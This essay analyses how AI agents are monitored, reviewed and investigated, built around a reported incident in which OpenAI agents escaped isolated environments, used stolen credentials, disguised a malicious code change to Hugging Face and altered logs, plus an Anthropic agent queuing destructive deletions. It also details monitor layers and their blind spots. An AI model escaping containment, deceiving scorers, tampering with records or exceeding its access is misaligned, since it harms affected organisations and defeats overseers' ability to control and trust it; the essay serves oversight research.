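1. Small classifiers, called activation probes, look for worrying patterns in the numbers inside the model as it works. OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little.
2. A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
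3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case from the full history and can run code to check evidence.
4. For sensitive work, software compares the transcript with network records before it decides whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also checks the probes by sending a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the second layer. This resembles the bank's sample of unflagged freezes, but a model reads the activity, so the check finds only what that model can detect. The most sensitive training runs and all internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reading model, so this sample doesn't test how much the monitor of coding agents misses. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks as ways to test that.

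Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computing. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* gives the company's August estimate as roughly 20% of the computing that the monitored models use. A bank could use much less by checking only the 5,000 freezes, but it would miss harm that an agent did through one of its million ordinary actions.

### Testing the new monitor on the old incident

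When OpenAI ran its new monitors on recorded behaviour from July, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, that was more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to prevent the break-in.

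This result deserves less weight because OpenAI had studied the incident for months and, for its retrospective reviews, had improved its monitors' ability to recognise this sort of behaviour. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the test itself and that no independent validation has appeared. The prediction also assumes that responders would have acted on the alert, which they did not do on 27 June.

A real case in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, much faster than in July. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days while it strengthened the controls. But the case is known because the monitors caught it, so it doesn't show how many others they missed.

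Even a fast review after the event leaves an agent time to do damage. Outlook Business reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and responders then have up to 30 minutes to rule it out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites a forensic analysis in which Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. At that average rate, the agents would take about 290 actions in the hour those two steps can take.

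For actions that are hard to undo, a check beforehand is safer than one afterwards. OpenAI has an AI reviewer that examines risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments on recorded runs from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Anthropic reports that an agent in its own offices tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. An AI reviewer blocked the commands before they ran, whereas a monitor that read the session half an hour later could only have reported the loss.

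### What Anthropic's users approve and reject

Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of its requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for a whole task.

The two rates don't measure the same thing. People may reject a plan because it is unsafe, clumsy or solves the wrong problem, while most single commands are harmless and deserve approval. Still, a rejection rate of 39% means that people read plans and judge them. Users see a plan at the start, when they are thinking about the task, and it describes a purpose they can judge, whereas they see a request to run one command in the middle of other work, and it may mean little by itself.

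This supports having a supervisor at the bank approve a rule or a list of accounts instead of thousands of separate freezes.

Many users also set the tool to skip some or all prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still saw. Staff at a bank that requires approvals may set up similar shortcuts, and the bank should log them.

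### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model then scored each session from 0 to 10 on harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 0 meant a reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file, and a 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

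Harm of at least severity level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those with AI review. Anthropic found that the share was lower with AI review at every severity level it tested.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and that makes them hard to interpret. With invented numbers, the same gap can appear when the two kinds of review are equally safe:

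| | Manual approval | AI review |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 950 | 2,500 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 60 | 60 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.06% | 0.06% |

In this example, the safety software flags more harmless sessions under AI review, perhaps because those sessions run longer. The bias could also go the other way, and AI review would then be even safer than the published figures suggest. To settle which way the bias goes, Anthropic would have to publish the share of all sessions that contained serious harm.

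The users weren't assigned at random either. AI review was optional at the time, so people who chose it may have been more experienced or worked on projects where an agent could do less damage. Manual approval may also look worse than it is. If the agent proposed a deletion and the user clicked "yes", the grader might still count the deletion as unrequested. And where users had written broad rules to skip the prompts, the harmful command may have run without anyone seeing it.

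The model used as a grader may make the same mistake as Anthropic's AI reviewer. In earlier tests, when the reviewer let a dangerous action through, it had usually misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. If the grader does the same, it will score the action as one the user requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. This mistake would not hide harm from actions that users approved by hand. Anthropic could check for this by having people grade a few hundred sessions of each kind without telling them which kind they were reading.

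The comparison agrees with the experiment on 1,053 testers, where random variation in users' projects and motives was not a concern but the setting was artificial. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, they are more convincing together than either is alone, although the same company ran both.

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, is a better model for testing. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of those that got past the AI reviewer. Anthropic improved the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these aren't the rates for ordinary traffic, because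 the attacks were designed to find weaknesses. But the improvement can't come from tailoring the reviewer to the test attacks, which is the doubt about OpenAI's test on its own incident.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

After monitoring flags a case, someone has to establish what happened. OpenAI let three outsiders try, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety research organizations. They describe their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

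The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The material consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought.

The first set of transcripts had only about 285 runs, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search finds the steps investigators already know about. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler test of whether the agent had used the message board. Some of these were already in the first set. The investigators then revised their account considerably. For example, they learned that a recurring label they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. If OpenAI had ended the inquiry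 after the planned two days, this mistake might not have been corrected.

METR says that most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) A rough calculation, which is not METR's, shows how long they would take to read. If each transcript had only one million tokens and a person read 20,000 tokens an hour, about 250 words a minute, reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours. That is about 42 years for one person reading six hours a day, as assumed for the bank's reviewers. At the same speed, three investigators working ten hours a day for six days could read fewer than four transcripts.

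So the investigators relied on AI readers, which OpenAI eventually allowed to process 400 million tokens a minute. At that speed, one pass through 1.3 billion tokens takes just over three minutes. The readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators struggled to check.

They found that the AI readers had poorer judgement than people. One reader left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but concedes that the inquiry would have been impossible without AI help.

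The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reader to look again, it wrote that the first summary might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change.

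The AI readers that reviewed OpenAI's transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR saw no sign that the readers lied to protect those agents, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Having a competitor's model also read the transcripts would have been a sensible second check, if OpenAI had been willing to allow it.

### The missing clock and the missing model

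Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing available. The investigators estimated them instead and checked their method against the exact times of 20 actions, which OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were accurate enough to chart activity by the hour.

Estimated times are less useful for establishing who knew what. If one agent posts a password and another uses it, the order of the two events shows who depended on whom, and an error of a few minutes can reverse the apparent order. In the baker's freeze, too, only the exact times show that the agent's reason came first. Software can record the time of each action as it happens with almost no effort.

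The investigators also had no access to the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred even its own researchers from using it. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the model to test what had led an agent to join the attack. A company could keep such a model available for supervised tests on computers with no outside connection, though it would first have to trust the isolation that failed in July.

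### What the agents had written

No person had asked these agents to justify their actions, but they gave reasons in their chains of thought, sometimes frankly. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized". METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway, because they expected it to help the group. Other agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and left.

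A monitor that read this text would have had plenty of evidence, which is why OpenAI so strongly emphasizes reading the chain of thought. But having to write down their doubts didn't stop the agents from acting. Similarly, agents in the *OverAct* experiment did no better when told only to justify their calls.

In one episode, an agent decided that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Its transcript therefore contained an apparent approval from an agent that had no power to give it. For this reason, the platform should fill in the record's authority and approver fields from the organisation's own list of people and permissions, whatever the agent believes.

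The outside inquiry also led to a somewhat different account of the agents' motive. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many were already sure that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI also describes agents that had found the hidden string days earlier and kept going because they thought the scorer would reject it, which partly fits METR's conclusion. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions more carefully would do little to stop an agent that was trying to deceive the scorer.

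### How far to trust the log

METR found that agents had altered parts of the records in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different copy from the one METR received.

The agents looked for ways to alter the records to make them look better because they had read that the scorer would examine how they obtained the hidden string. OpenAI had never switched that check on. Expecting a review changed the agents' behaviour, as it is supposed to with people, but it led some of them to tamper with the evidence. If the bank tells its agent that auditors read one freeze in 50, it should test whether the agent tampers with records as well as whether it takes more care.

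A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones, so a log is only as reliable as the separation between the agent and the software that writes it. The bank should run the logging software on a machine the agent cannot reach, and regularly compare the log with records that someone else keeps.

Two parts of the Hugging Face inquiries relied on this kind of comparison. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and its investigators had independently found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The companies could connect their cases because each had evidence the other didn't control.

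To estimate how much was missing from their collection of transcripts, the METR investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They judged from this that the agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, though because of gaps in the transcripts they had only a little over 90% of the actions. A bank can run the same check by picking 100 frozen accounts at random from its payments system and looking for the action record of each. If four have no record, the log is incomplete, even if it is well protected.

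### Twelve weeks in Australia

People outside the company may need to know about an incident long before anyone has explained it. A portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

The two dates don't show whether the time between them was spent detecting the access, investigating it or deciding whom to tell. In any case, the portal's operator can't change passwords, warn patients or look for other intruders who used the same route until it hears of the access. It may also lose evidence. An operator that deletes its access logs after 60 days would have none left from 18 June by the time it was told.

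Hugging Face fared better mainly because it noticed the attack itself. It cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face that same day, 20 July, and told the public a day later. The long delay came earlier, between the first warnings and the alert that led to an investigation.

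A company should tell an affected organisation as soon as it has credible evidence of access, and send the explanation when it has one. Early notices will sometimes be wrong and create some unnecessary work for the recipient, but that is a minor problem compared with 12 weeks in which nobody at the portal knew to look.

### The case for independent inquiries

The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, and others invented results or tried to hide what they had done. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations.

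Besides the sequence of events, METR's list of questions covers whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, which training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company's planned remedy would address the cause. To answer them, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

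Companies can object that inquiries take too much money and staff time. Giving each of the 44 incidents the same computing credits as the Hugging Face inquiry would cost $17.6 million in total, but most would need far less because few involve a thousand agents. Skilled investigators are probably scarcer than money, and they can't improve safeguards while they are investigating. These limits support choosing cases by severity and novelty, as the bank does with referrals, but they are a weak argument for leaving the worst cases to the company alone.

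Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models and may contain attack methods that work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Outsiders cannot check this, but a regulator with a duty of confidentiality could do so by reading both versions.

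OpenAI's control over the scope limited the inquiry more. It set the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the nature of the test contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. So although the alert of 27 June fell within the period, no independent party examined why the run was allowed to continue. The outside security experts, including the firm CrowdStrike, were working for OpenAI and its lawyers. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responded to the early signs.

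METR depends on good relations with AI companies. It acknowledges that the risk of discouraging them from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visits and supplying more data when the investigators found gaps. But a company that invites an inquiry can end it when it no longer finds the inquiry useful.

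A law could require an inquiry after any incident above a certain severity and let an outside body set the questions. Companies might then classify incidents as less severe or keep less detailed logs, so the law would also have to require the records and penalise companies that fail to keep them. Until such a law exists, investigators can at least publish the questions they were not allowed to ask, as METR did. On a smaller scale, the bank also faces a choice about who sets the questions when its supervisor refers the baker's case. If the fraud department decides which weeks and which freezes the auditor may examine, the auditor may never examine the department's decision to buy the name-matching tool.
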